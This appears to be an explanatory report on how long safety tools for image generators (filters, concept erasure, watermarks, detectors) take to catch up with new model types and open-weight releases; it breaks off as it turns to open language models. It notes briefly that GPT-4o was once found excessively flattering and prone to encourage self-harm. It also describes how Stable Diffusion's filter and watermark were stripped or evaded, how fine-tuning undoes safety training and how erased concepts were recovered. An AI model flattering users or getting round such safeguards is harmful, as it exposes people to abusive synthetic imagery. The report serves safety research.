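# The Lag Between New Kinds of AI Model and the Safety Tools Built for Them

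## Generative models, safeguards and how a lag is measured

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large collection of examples, such as photographs or text, and then produces similar items. Developers and researchers build safeguards for these models: software that blocks certain requests, edits that remove a capability, tests for dangerous behaviour, and marks or classifiers that help people recognise synthetic content. Many safeguards depend on the inner workings of one kind of model. When developers change how a model works or how they release it to the public, some of the protection stops working, and the safety lag is the time it takes someone to build a replacement.

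A new model paradigm is a change big enough that safety tools must be rebuilt. Four paradigms matter here: generative adversarial networks (GANs), diffusion models, autoregressive image models, and models with open weights, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The first three are ways of making an image, but open weights are a way of releasing any type of model, so one system can belong to two paradigms.

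### How the models produce an image

Image generation began to turn from a niche research topic into a widely used technology in 2014, according to Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a survey of the main model families. That was the year Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator looks at an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two: the discriminator gets better at telling real from generated, and the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator misjudges. With $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $x$ for a real image and $z$ for the random input, the two networks play this game:

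$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, which can mislead because the discriminator is not a safety tool. Only the generator is needed to produce an image. They also proved that, with enough capacity, training ends when the discriminator gives every image a ½ probability of being real, which is no better than chance. Detecting GAN images in circulation therefore requires a separate detector.

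Diffusion models work by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. During training, the program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (the clean image) towards 0 (pure noise) as the step $t$ increases. A network is trained to predict the noise in the noisy version. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often dozens of times. Text-to-image systems add a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers, and those numbers guide every step. Many systems also run these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Each step acts on the whole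 image, and many safeguards for diffusion models make use of this.

An autoregressive image model builds a picture roughly the way a chatbot builds a sentence. First it needs an alphabet. An encoder compresses the image into a grid of vectors, and a quantiser swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The image becomes a grid of whole numbers, called tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then learns to predict each token from the prompt $p$ and the tokens before it:

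$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, p)$$

A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. The older variant predicts the grid one token at a time, usually row by row. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed predicting whole grids instead, starting with a single token for the entire image and moving to progressively finer grids, with all the tokens in each grid produced at once. The codebook had 4,096 entries. On a standard test, this "next-scale" method cut the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 18.65 to 1.73. It ran about 20 times faster than the paper's autoregressive baseline. It also beat comparable diffusion models, which the paper describes as a first for this style of model.

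### What open weights change

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and sees every request. Once a model's weights can be downloaded, whatever its architecture, other people can run it without the developer seeing their requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filter outside the model, and no one can monitor use centrally. The paper adds that users can train the model further (fine-tuning), which can undo its safety training or add harmful abilities.

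No one can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier for casual misusers. Removal does little against someone who already has a copy. A safeguard that arrives two years after an open release therefore protects later models, but the original stays in circulation without it.

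Open weights also help the people who build safeguards. Outside researchers cannot edit weights that a company keeps private, and much of the published work on removing concepts from image models relies on downloadable weights. Releasing a model's weights can therefore allow misuse to begin while also giving defenders their first chance to work.

### Five families of safeguard

Filters are the simplest family of safeguards. They check the prompt before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user, without changing the model. In principle, a filter that examines finished pictures depends little on how a model made them, so it should withstand a change of architecture better than most safeguards, though it is the least robust of them when a model's weights are open.

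Concept erasure changes a model's weights to remove an unwanted concept. Part of its appeal is that it avoids deleting the offending images from the training data and retraining from scratch, which Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call prohibitively expensive. Their own erasure method takes four minutes per concept. A typical method for diffusion models adjusts the noise predictor so that a prompt naming the concept guides it toward something else. Some related methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the sampling steps instead.

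Both versions depend heavily on the diffusion design. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the methods do not carry over to autoregressive models. First, the parts to edit are in the core of a large language model rather than in a separate image network with its own text encoder. Second, the model works patch by patch, so an edit aimed at the whole image is harder to apply. Third, language models encode related meanings in richer, more tangled ways, so erasing "nudity" can leave "naked" untouched.

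Curating the training data does a similar job before the model learns the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that it prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues find that it works better for broad scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. It also can't protect a model that has already been released.

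Evaluations are run on the finished model and inform the decision to release it. They include tests of what the model can do and benchmarks that score other safeguards. When a model's weights are open, an evaluator also has to assess what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, as well as what it does as released. New architectures also need new test material. For example, Fan and colleagues had to build a benchmark for concept erasure in autoregressive models along with their method.

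Detectors examine a model's output, often on the platform where people share it. They don't need the developer's cooperation, but they need a trace to look for. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *D³QE*, describe detectors that look for the high-frequency artefacts of GANs or the noise patterns of diffusion models. Their own detector, for autoregressive models, uses a different trace. When images are encoded as tokens from a codebook, real photographs include a long tail of rare tokens, whereas generated images concentrate on the common ones. To train and test the detector, they assembled what they describe as the first benchmark for images from autoregressive models, with 152,000 real pictures and 152,000 generated ones from seven models.

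Provenance tools attach a record of origin to the content. Some add signed metadata to the file, and others hide a watermark in the image. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes how watermarking methods add the mark at very different stages. One method for diffusion models marks the training images, so that the model learns to reproduce the mark. Another, Stable Signature, alters the decoder. Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the starting noise and recovers it by running the diffusion process backwards. Autoregressive models don't have that kind of starting noise or a diffusion process to reverse.

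Meintz and colleagues borrowed from text watermarks instead. Their method splits the codebook at random into a green list and a red list, and nudges the model towards green tokens. A detector then counts the green tokens in a suspect image. The text method still had to be adapted, because text converts back into exactly the same tokens, while an image that has passed through the decoder and encoder often comes back with different ones. The image version therefore relies on a statistical test that tolerates mismatches.

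### Choosing when the clock starts and stops

The lag is the date of a protective event minus the date of a risky one, and the field has no settled convention for choosing either event. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that few shared metrics exist for judging how mature a safeguard is or how well it performs over time.

The research paper is the easiest starting point to put a date on, but it is usually the furthest from any harm. The diffusion models that Ho and colleagues reported in 2020, for example, did not take text prompts, so users could not ask for a particular picture. The right paper can also be hard to choose. Autoregressive image generation goes back to systems that predicted a picture pixel by pixel, and for years its results trailed those of diffusion. A lag measured from the first autoregressive paper would include a long period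 when hardly anyone had reason to build safeguards for such models.

The first public release is a better marker of exposure, since outsiders can then use the model. But some releases are crude, or slow, or need expensive hardware. The start that matters most for harm is the first release good enough and easy enough for mass misuse, and it is also the hardest to pin down, because "good enough" depends on the misuse and "easy enough" on the user. (The time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability has its own name, the adaptation buffer.)

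The end of the lag can be set at any of three stages of maturity. The first method is the earliest published safeguard designed for the paradigm. An independently tested method is one that has kept working when people other than its developers tried to defeat it. Default use begins when leading models of the paradigm ship with the safeguard switched on.

The gap between a first method and a tested one can be large. *SuMa* (2025), a paper on concept erasure for diffusion models, divides the field into two generations. Methods in the first generation removed unwanted content while keeping image quality. Attackers then found ways to bring the content back, which led to the second generation. Even second-generation methods are not necessarily independently tested, because their authors usually choose the attacks, and a method that survives those may still fail against attacks chosen by someone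 else.

The date a safeguard came into default use means little without a test result showing how well it works. For example, a developer might ship a filter with a model's first release and learn within weeks that users can defeat it. The lag to default use would then be zero, but nobody would be much safer.

The length of the lag also depends on how a paradigm is defined. Fan and colleagues describe their method as the first systematic one for autoregressive image models, and *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) presents the first effective framework for next-scale models. Both claims can be right. The lag ends with Fan and colleagues' method if all autoregressive image models count as one paradigm, but it lasts until the later paper if next-scale prediction counts as a separate one.

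### One history, nine lags

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A new kind of image model comes out in month 0. In month 6 a research group publishes the first concept-erasure method for it. In month 10 another group shows that the erased content comes back. A version that withstands outside attackers appears in month 24, and by month 30 the leading models ship with it switched on.

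Measured from release, the lag was 6 months to the first method, 24 months to the independently tested method, and 30 months to default use. All three figures are correct. Someone who wrote about the case in month 9 would have reported a quick success, because the bad news didn't come until month 10.

Now let the research paper precede the release by nine months, and let an easy-to-use version follow the release by four. The same history then yields nine answers, in months:

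| Clock starts at | First method (month 6) | Independently tested method (month 24) | Default use (month 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper (month −9) | 15 | 33 | 39 |
| First public release (month 0) | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Release fit for mass misuse (month 4) | 2 | 20 | 26 |

The measured lags range from 2 to 39 months. This variation is most misleading in comparisons between paradigms. Suppose two paradigms had exactly the history above, and a writer measured the older one's lag to its tested method and the newer one's to its first method. The lag would seem to have shrunk from 24 months to 6, although the two histories were identical. This mistake is easy to make because a recent paradigm may have only a first method.

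If a paradigm is 20 months old and still has no independently tested safeguard, its lag is "more than 20 months". Leaving such cases out of an average because their final lag is unknown would remove the slow cases and make the field look faster than it is.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Only release histories provide the dates needed to measure a lag in months, but they reveal little about its causes. A year between a model and its first safeguard may mean that the problem was hard or that nobody had tried to solve it. Publication dates also miss companies' private work, so a history based on papers may date the first safeguard too late.

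Experiments that apply an old safeguard to a new kind of model get closer to the cause of a lag, since they show whether the safeguard still works and often why it fails. They cannot show how long a replacement will take. Many of them also appear in papers that propose a replacement, whose authors have some interest in the old method doing badly, and a clumsy adaptation will fail even if the original method is sound. In *Obliviate* (2026), a direct translation of a diffusion erasure method ruined an autoregressive model's images before it removed the concept. *Obliviate* traced the problem to how the translation set up its comparisons and updates. Erasure succeeded after both were fixed, so the old idea needed re-engineering, which is a smaller job than starting afresh.

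In a stress test, researchers try to break a safeguard. One clear success proves that the safeguard has a hole, but a failure shows only that those attacks, with that much effort, did not work. Yin and colleagues found that lower-effort searches for leftover traces of an erased concept capture that concept less well than thorough ones. A model that passes a low-effort test may therefore still fail a more thorough one.

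Field data, such as counts of abusive images or surveys of which safeguards developers have switched on, are the only direct evidence about harm and protection outside the laboratory. These data are incomplete, especially for open-weight models, where the concern is greatest, because nobody can see most uses of them. Bengio and colleagues say that models change too quickly for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. A rise in reported abuse may reflect a missing safeguard, a more popular model or more diligent reporting, and researchers cannot tell which from the count alone.

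Theory is useful for working out how the pieces should fit together, such as what a delay in release would achieve if defenders used the time well. To judge whether defenders would do so, researchers need numbers from the other kinds of evidence. Any errors in those numbers carry over, including errors from choosing the wrong start or end point when measuring the lag.

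## Release histories: GANs and diffusion image models

The GAN paper appeared in June 2014, but for more than three years few people outside research had an easy way to misuse the technology. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open text-to-image model, had its weights released only eight months after the paper behind it. Defenders mostly built detectors for GANs and face swaps, but they responded to diffusion models with filters, edits to the weights and watermarks, some of them within months.

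### GANs and face swaps

Safety researchers had little to do when GANs were new. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies' choices shape misuse, describes these early models as unstable and prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing the same few images. People could often tell their images from real photographs.

Public alarm began with face swapping. In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and others soon turned the method into free software. The original tool used autoencoders, networks that compress a face and rebuild it, so it was not strictly a GAN, though some later versions added a GAN-style discriminator. Kamachee and colleagues date a marked rise in "nudification" tools to 2017 onwards and attribute it partly to open software from online communities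 devoted to synthetic sexual content. A 2022 essay by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew on the risks of open image generators cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

In early 2019 Nvidia published the code for StyleGAN, a narrow tool that generates convincing portraits of people who do not exist. GANs that took text prompts, such as AttnGAN and DM-GAN, did badly on standard benchmarks and struggled with complicated scenes, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Before 2022, the most accessible ways of making an image from a prompt took a lot of expertise and left visible flaws.

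The first responses dealt with faces in video. In 2018 Darius Afchar and colleagues published MesoNet, a small neural network designed to detect face swaps from mid-sized image details, since video compression tends to destroy finer ones. In 2019 FaceForensics++ gave researchers a benchmark of 1,000 videos, each altered by several manipulation methods, so they could compare detectors on the same material.

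In December 2019 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published a detector that recognised the output of many generators, including StyleGAN, even though they had trained it on images from a single GAN. Their paper's title ended with the caveat "for now", and detectors did struggle with later generators. In 2020 the best entry in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest run by Facebook and partners, reached about 83% accuracy on the public test set but only about 65% on videos that the organisers had held back.

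Wang and colleagues' detector appeared five and a half years after the GAN paper, but less than a year after the release of StyleGAN's code. The shorter lag is closer to the period of real exposure, because GAN images were too poor to fool many people for most of the longer one. The contest result suggests a longer lag by a stricter standard. More than two years after face-swap software reached the public, the best detector in a large field still misjudged about a third of unfamiliar videos.

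Provenance standards came later still. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021, and it published its first specification in 2022. The specification's signed metadata works the same way whichever kind of model made the image, so the standard did not need a redesign when diffusion models arrived.

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods for building watermarks into the generator worked only for GANs, which latent diffusion models were by then beginning to replace in most applications. Developers also had to include the watermark from the start of training, which was expensive if the method turned out to be flawed.

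### From a research paper to public weights

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, December 2021) showed how to run diffusion on a compressed version of an image, known as a latent, instead of on the pixels. This sharply reduced the computation needed. The paper also added cross-attention layers, through which a text prompt influences the image. Several safeguards later edited these layers.

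Stable Diffusion made this design available to the public. Stability AI, the company behind the release, announced access for researchers on 10 August 2022. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), a news report of 18 August, put the number of researchers at just over a thousand and noted that the system lacked the filters of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had been available under controlled access since April. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers added a filter to the code three days before the public release. The commit history on Hugging Face, which hosted the model, shows that the filter's weights were added on 20 August.

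Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August, 12 days after releasing it to researchers. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew recount that someone had leaked the model's weights a few days earlier, so the public release may have made little difference. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company announced a permissive licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package". It added that users could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer.

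The package also had a watermark. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 2007 technique that changes a particular frequency in the finished image. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a trivial change to the source code removed it.

Stable Diffusion therefore had two safeguards on by default the day it was publicly released, so by that measure its lag was zero. However, both safeguards acted on the image after the model had generated it, and neither was included in the model's weights.

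Kamachee and colleagues place the last step towards widespread misuse slightly later. At first, people who misused the model to make intimate imagery mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces it could already reproduce. In September 2022, a personalisation method called DreamBooth let people adapt an image model to a particular person using only three to five pictures, which extended the threat to almost anyone with photographs online. If the lag is measured from when the model became fit for mass misuse, it would start then, about a month after the weights came out.

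### How the shipped filter works

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to give an image and a caption that describes it similar embeddings, so the embedding of the word "nudity" should be near those of nude images.

Rando and colleagues worked out the rest from the public code, since the developers had not documented it. Stable Diffusion first makes a complete image. CLIP converts the image $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, and the filter compares this with 17 stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each standing for a sensitive concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and the filter blacks out the image if

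$$\cos\big(e(x),\, c_i\big) > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

Before this comparison, the filter checks the image against three "special care" concepts, all of which refer to depictions of children. If the image is close to any of them, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

The developers published the concepts only as embeddings and later explained that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so it let violent and gory images through even when they showed children.

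The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they substituted Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP places images of Trump close to one of the stored concepts. An application developer could hardly anticipate this mistake without knowing what the concepts were.

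The filter is separate from the diffusion process, which let the developers build it on an existing model, CLIP, but also made it easy to remove. The model's documentation, in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes the model as intended for use with the filter, but the weights work just as well without it. Within months, researchers found that the image site Lexica was apparently producing pictures that the filter would have withheld. Rando and colleagues also found that the filter was easy to evade where it was still running.

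### Safe Latent Diffusion

The first diffusion-specific safeguard in this history came in November 2022, three months after the public release. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) changed the denoising steps to steer the model away from unwanted content while it was still forming the picture.

Their method builds on classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making a diffusion model follow a prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $p$ and once without any text. The difference between the two predictions indicates what the prompt contributes, and the program exaggerates that difference. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a fixed text $S$ that lists unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and cruelty. With $z_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$ and $s_g$ for the strength of guidance, the adjusted noise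 prediction is

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\big[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

The term $\gamma$ pushes the picture away from $S$. The factor $\mu$ limits this push to the parts of the latent where the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content, and is zero elsewhere, so a harmless prompt should produce nearly the same picture as it would without the correction. The user can also delay the correction for a few steps, which preserves the overall composition and changes only what develops later.

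To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built a new benchmark, I2P, from 4,703 real user prompts associated with seven kinds of inappropriate content. Only 1.5% of the prompts contained toxic language, but two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from them as inappropriate. A list of banned words would not have prevented most of these images. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share to 9%, and much of that may be error, since the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at roughly the same rate.

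Safe Latent Diffusion did little harm to image quality. One statistical measure worsened at stronger settings, but participants in a user study slightly preferred the images made with the safeguard. Anyone with a copy of the model can bypass it, as people had already done with the filter, because it runs during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore works better for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for one the public can download.

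### Erased Stable Diffusion

In March 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues' *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* moved the safeguard into the model's weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no training images, only the name of the concept to remove. It uses the model's own predictions for that concept to train the model to avoid generating it.

The starting point is a description of the model they wanted. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces an image $x$, and let $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. The edited model, with weights $\theta$, should make an image less likely the more strongly it shows the concept:

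$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large image model, but a diffusion model's noise predictions indicate how they change as the image changes. Bayes' rule and a standard result linking those changes to noise predictions turn the expression into a training target:

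$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the concept's contribution, calculated as the noise the original model predicts when the prompt names the concept minus the noise it predicts with no prompt. Ordinary guidance adds this difference to steer towards a concept, whereas ESD subtracts it.

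Training begins with two copies of Stable Diffusion, a frozen one that serves as the teacher and a trainable one that becomes the edited model. In each round, the trainable copy partly denoises an image with the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh", as its prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without it. The program combines the two predictions into the target above and adjusts the trainable copy to bring its own prediction closer to that target. For example, if the frozen copy predicts 0.5 for one value in the latent with the name and 0.2 without it, then with $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$. After 1,000 such updates, prompting the edited model with "Van Gogh" steers its images away from Van Gogh's style.

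The effect of the erasure also depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, which ties the erasure to the words of the prompt and suits an artist's name. A model can produce nudity unprompted, so for that concept Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u, which trains the other layers instead.

On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, according to an automatic detector. ESD cut this to 134, while Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417. In a study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how closely images resembled a chosen artist's work. The average fell from 3.21 for the original model to 1.12 after erasure.

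Stronger erasure did more damage to a model's ability to draw other things. The next table shows this trade-off for models with nudity erased. A standard image classifier was used to check whether they could still draw ordinary objects.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity cases removed | Drop in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase without affecting others. Across ten classes, erasure reduced correct recognition of the target class from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but it also reduced recognition of the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches largely remained after erasure, with the model tending to remove the crosses and leave the building.

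Gandikota and colleagues argued that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, which would have made an edited model safe to distribute. Their experiments did not establish this, because they measured the edited model's output on fixed sets of prompts and made no determined attempt to bring the concept back. Later researchers recovered erased concepts. ESD, a first method for open diffusion weights, came seven months after the public release and about six after DreamBooth, but it had not yet been independently tested.

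### Watermarks for diffusion models

Stable Signature appeared in the same month as ESD and applied a similar approach to provenance, building the watermark into the model instead of adding it to finished images. Fernandez and colleagues first trained a network to read a hidden 48-bit message from an image. They then adjusted the decoder of a latent diffusion model until every image it produced carried one chosen message. The adjustment took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Because the diffusion process did not change, a developer could add the watermark to a finished model, which the GAN methods had not allowed.

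To check an image, the reader network extracts 48 bits and a program counts how many match the signature. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance. With the threshold set to flag one unmarked image in a billion, the test recognised 99% of unmodified generated images, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of the picture, and 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed. Fernandez and colleagues calculated the one-in-a-billion rate from a statistical model, because measuring it directly would take an enormous number of images. They tested images from Meta's own diffusion model rather than from Stable Diffusion.

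They compared this with the best detector they knew of that worked without a watermark, which caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. A platform receiving a billion images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million of them to catch half of the fakes. By this comparison, a watermark is a far better tool, provided the image came from a model that adds one.

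Tree-Ring, published in May 2023, hides a watermark in the random noise from which diffusion starts. With the common samplers, the same noise and prompt produce the same image.

A pattern placed directly in the noise might show up in the picture, so Tree-Ring works on the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The program replaces the random values in a circle around the lowest frequencies with a secret key. In the main version, the key consists of concentric rings, each with one constant value, which give the method its name. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, but the rings look the same after rotation, so the mark can survive. The program draws the ring values from the same bell-shaped distribution as ordinary noise, to disturb the model as little as possible. It then converts the result back into noise, and the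 model generates an image as usual.

Detection runs the process in reverse. From the finished image, the program estimates the noise that the model started from. It doesn't need to know the prompt. It takes the Fourier transform of the estimate, $\mathcal{F}(x'_T)$, and measures its average distance from the key $k$ over the marked region $M$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \big|\,k_i - \mathcal{F}(x'_T)_i\,\big|$$

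A small distance means the image probably carries the mark. Wen and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability that an unmarked image would match this closely by chance, so the owner can choose an acceptable rate of false accusations.

The mark slightly alters the layout of the scene and leaves no pattern on top of the pixels, so people cannot see it. But Wen and colleagues designed the method for a company that runs the model itself and lets customers send requests. Someone who downloads the weights chooses their own starting noise and has no reason to include the key. In August 2023 Google DeepMind launched SynthID, a watermark for pictures from Google's own image generator, which Google also ran itself. A large developer was now using a watermark by default, a year after Stable Diffusion's release, but SynthID did not mark images from anyone else's model.

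| Safeguard | Date | Months after latent diffusion paper | Months after public Stable Diffusion weights | Part of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | August 2022 | 8 | 0 | No |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | November 2022 | 11 | 3 | No |
| ESD | March 2023 | 15 | 7 | Yes |
| Stable Signature | March 2023 | 15 | 7 | Yes |
| Tree-Ring | May 2023 | 17 | 9 | No |
| SynthID | August 2023 | 20 | 12 | Closed model |

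Companies running diffusion models on their own servers waited three months or less for a first safety method, while people who wanted a safeguard built into the downloaded weights waited seven months. Even then, neither ESD nor Stable Signature could change the copies of the original Stable Diffusion weights on other people's computers.

### The delay in the training data

Problems in Stable Diffusion's training data were being corrected more slowly. In March 2022, the non-profit organisation LAION published LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned web images. Researchers had criticised a smaller predecessor for its pornographic and otherwise harmful content, and LAION responded by labelling potentially inappropriate images in the new dataset. It left them in so that others could study them, and advised against using the data in deployed products without careful investigation.

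Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a subset of 2.32 billion English pairs and kept the labelled images. Schramowski and colleagues found that 90% of the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "Japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. Stable Diffusion reproduced the skew, generating nude images more than 75% of the time for the equivalent prompt about Japan, compared with an average of 35%.

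In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. The report came 21 months after the dataset was published and the cleaned version eight months after that, for a total lag of 29 months. Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for 16 months when the report came out.

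Schramowski and colleagues had advised against removing all inappropriate material from training data, because Safe Latent Diffusion can steer away from a subject only if the model recognises it. Their results suggest a compromise, since combining filtered training data with Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than using either alone. Their argument is not a reason to keep images of child abuse, which LAION's labels did not single out.

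### Flow-based models and erasure in 2026

Many diffusion models released since ESD use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which a noisy image should move to become clean) instead of the noise. The best-known open example is FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) explains why ESD is poorly suited to FLUX. The older networks usually had fewer than a billion parameters, while FLUX has 12 billion, so retraining even part of it takes a lot of compute. FLUX also has no separate cross-attention layers of the kind that ESD-x edits, because its blocks process text and image together. In addition, FLUX's developers trained the fast version, FLUX.1 [schnell], to run at a fixed guidance setting, but ESD needs to vary the guidance to build its target.

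A replacement, EraseAnything, which adapts erasure to this type of model, appeared in December 2024, within five months of FLUX. The old idea carried over in part. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a method for removing several concepts at once, describes an adaptation that applies ESD's negative guidance to velocities and penalises the network's attention to the words that name the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as reward optimisation, in which training reinforces outputs that score well.

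SHIFT suppresses an unwanted concept without retraining the model. Konovalova and colleagues compare the network's internal activity on pairs of prompts, with and without the concept, and subtract the average difference during generation. On the I2P prompts, this cut detections of nudity from FLUX.1 [schnell] from 612 to 105. The best method that retrained the weights left more than three times as many. That comparison may overstate SHIFT's advantage, since several of the other methods were developed for older models and had no recommended settings for FLUX. The more important limitation is that SHIFT leaves the concept in the weights. Konovalova and colleagues present it as a tool for companies that host a model, and Safe Latent Diffusion had the same limitation in 2022.

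Concept erasure is also still incomplete in older diffusion models. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods now deal well with narrow targets, such as a cartoon character or a named person, but do worse on broad ones. An attempt to erase "violence" may remove the blood but leave the gunfights and riots. Cai and colleagues therefore represent a concept by several typical examples and steer the model away from whichever is closest to the prompt. On I2P, a classifier flagged 35.6% of images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12.2% after ESD (a figure taken from an earlier paper) and 5.2% with their own method. They tested a model from 2022, so the improvement is weak evidence about newer systems.

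Developers also have to erase more than one concept, often at different times. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) addresses interference between successive edits and still uses ESD as one of its baselines. Some methods train against attempts to recover an erased concept. Yin and colleagues explain that a thorough search for what remains of the concept has to recalculate its objective at every step, so stronger protection has usually required much more computation.

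Stability AI states in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* that when testing reveals a harmful capability, it fine-tunes the model further to remove the concepts involved. The company adds that a British police unit took part in tests of Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and that the testers could not produce child abuse material. This is the developer's own account of one model, and it does not show how well the removal holds up once other people can modify the weights.

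## Release histories: open language-model weights

Meta's LLaMA, announced in February 2023, was a transformer that predicted text one token at a time, like OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. A filter or benchmark built for GPT-3 would have worked on it with little change. But about a week after the announcement, anyone could download LLaMA's weights. Most of the protection around earlier language models had depended on the models running on a company's server, so developers now needed safeguards that would still work when other people ran the model on their own computers.

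### What the server had provided

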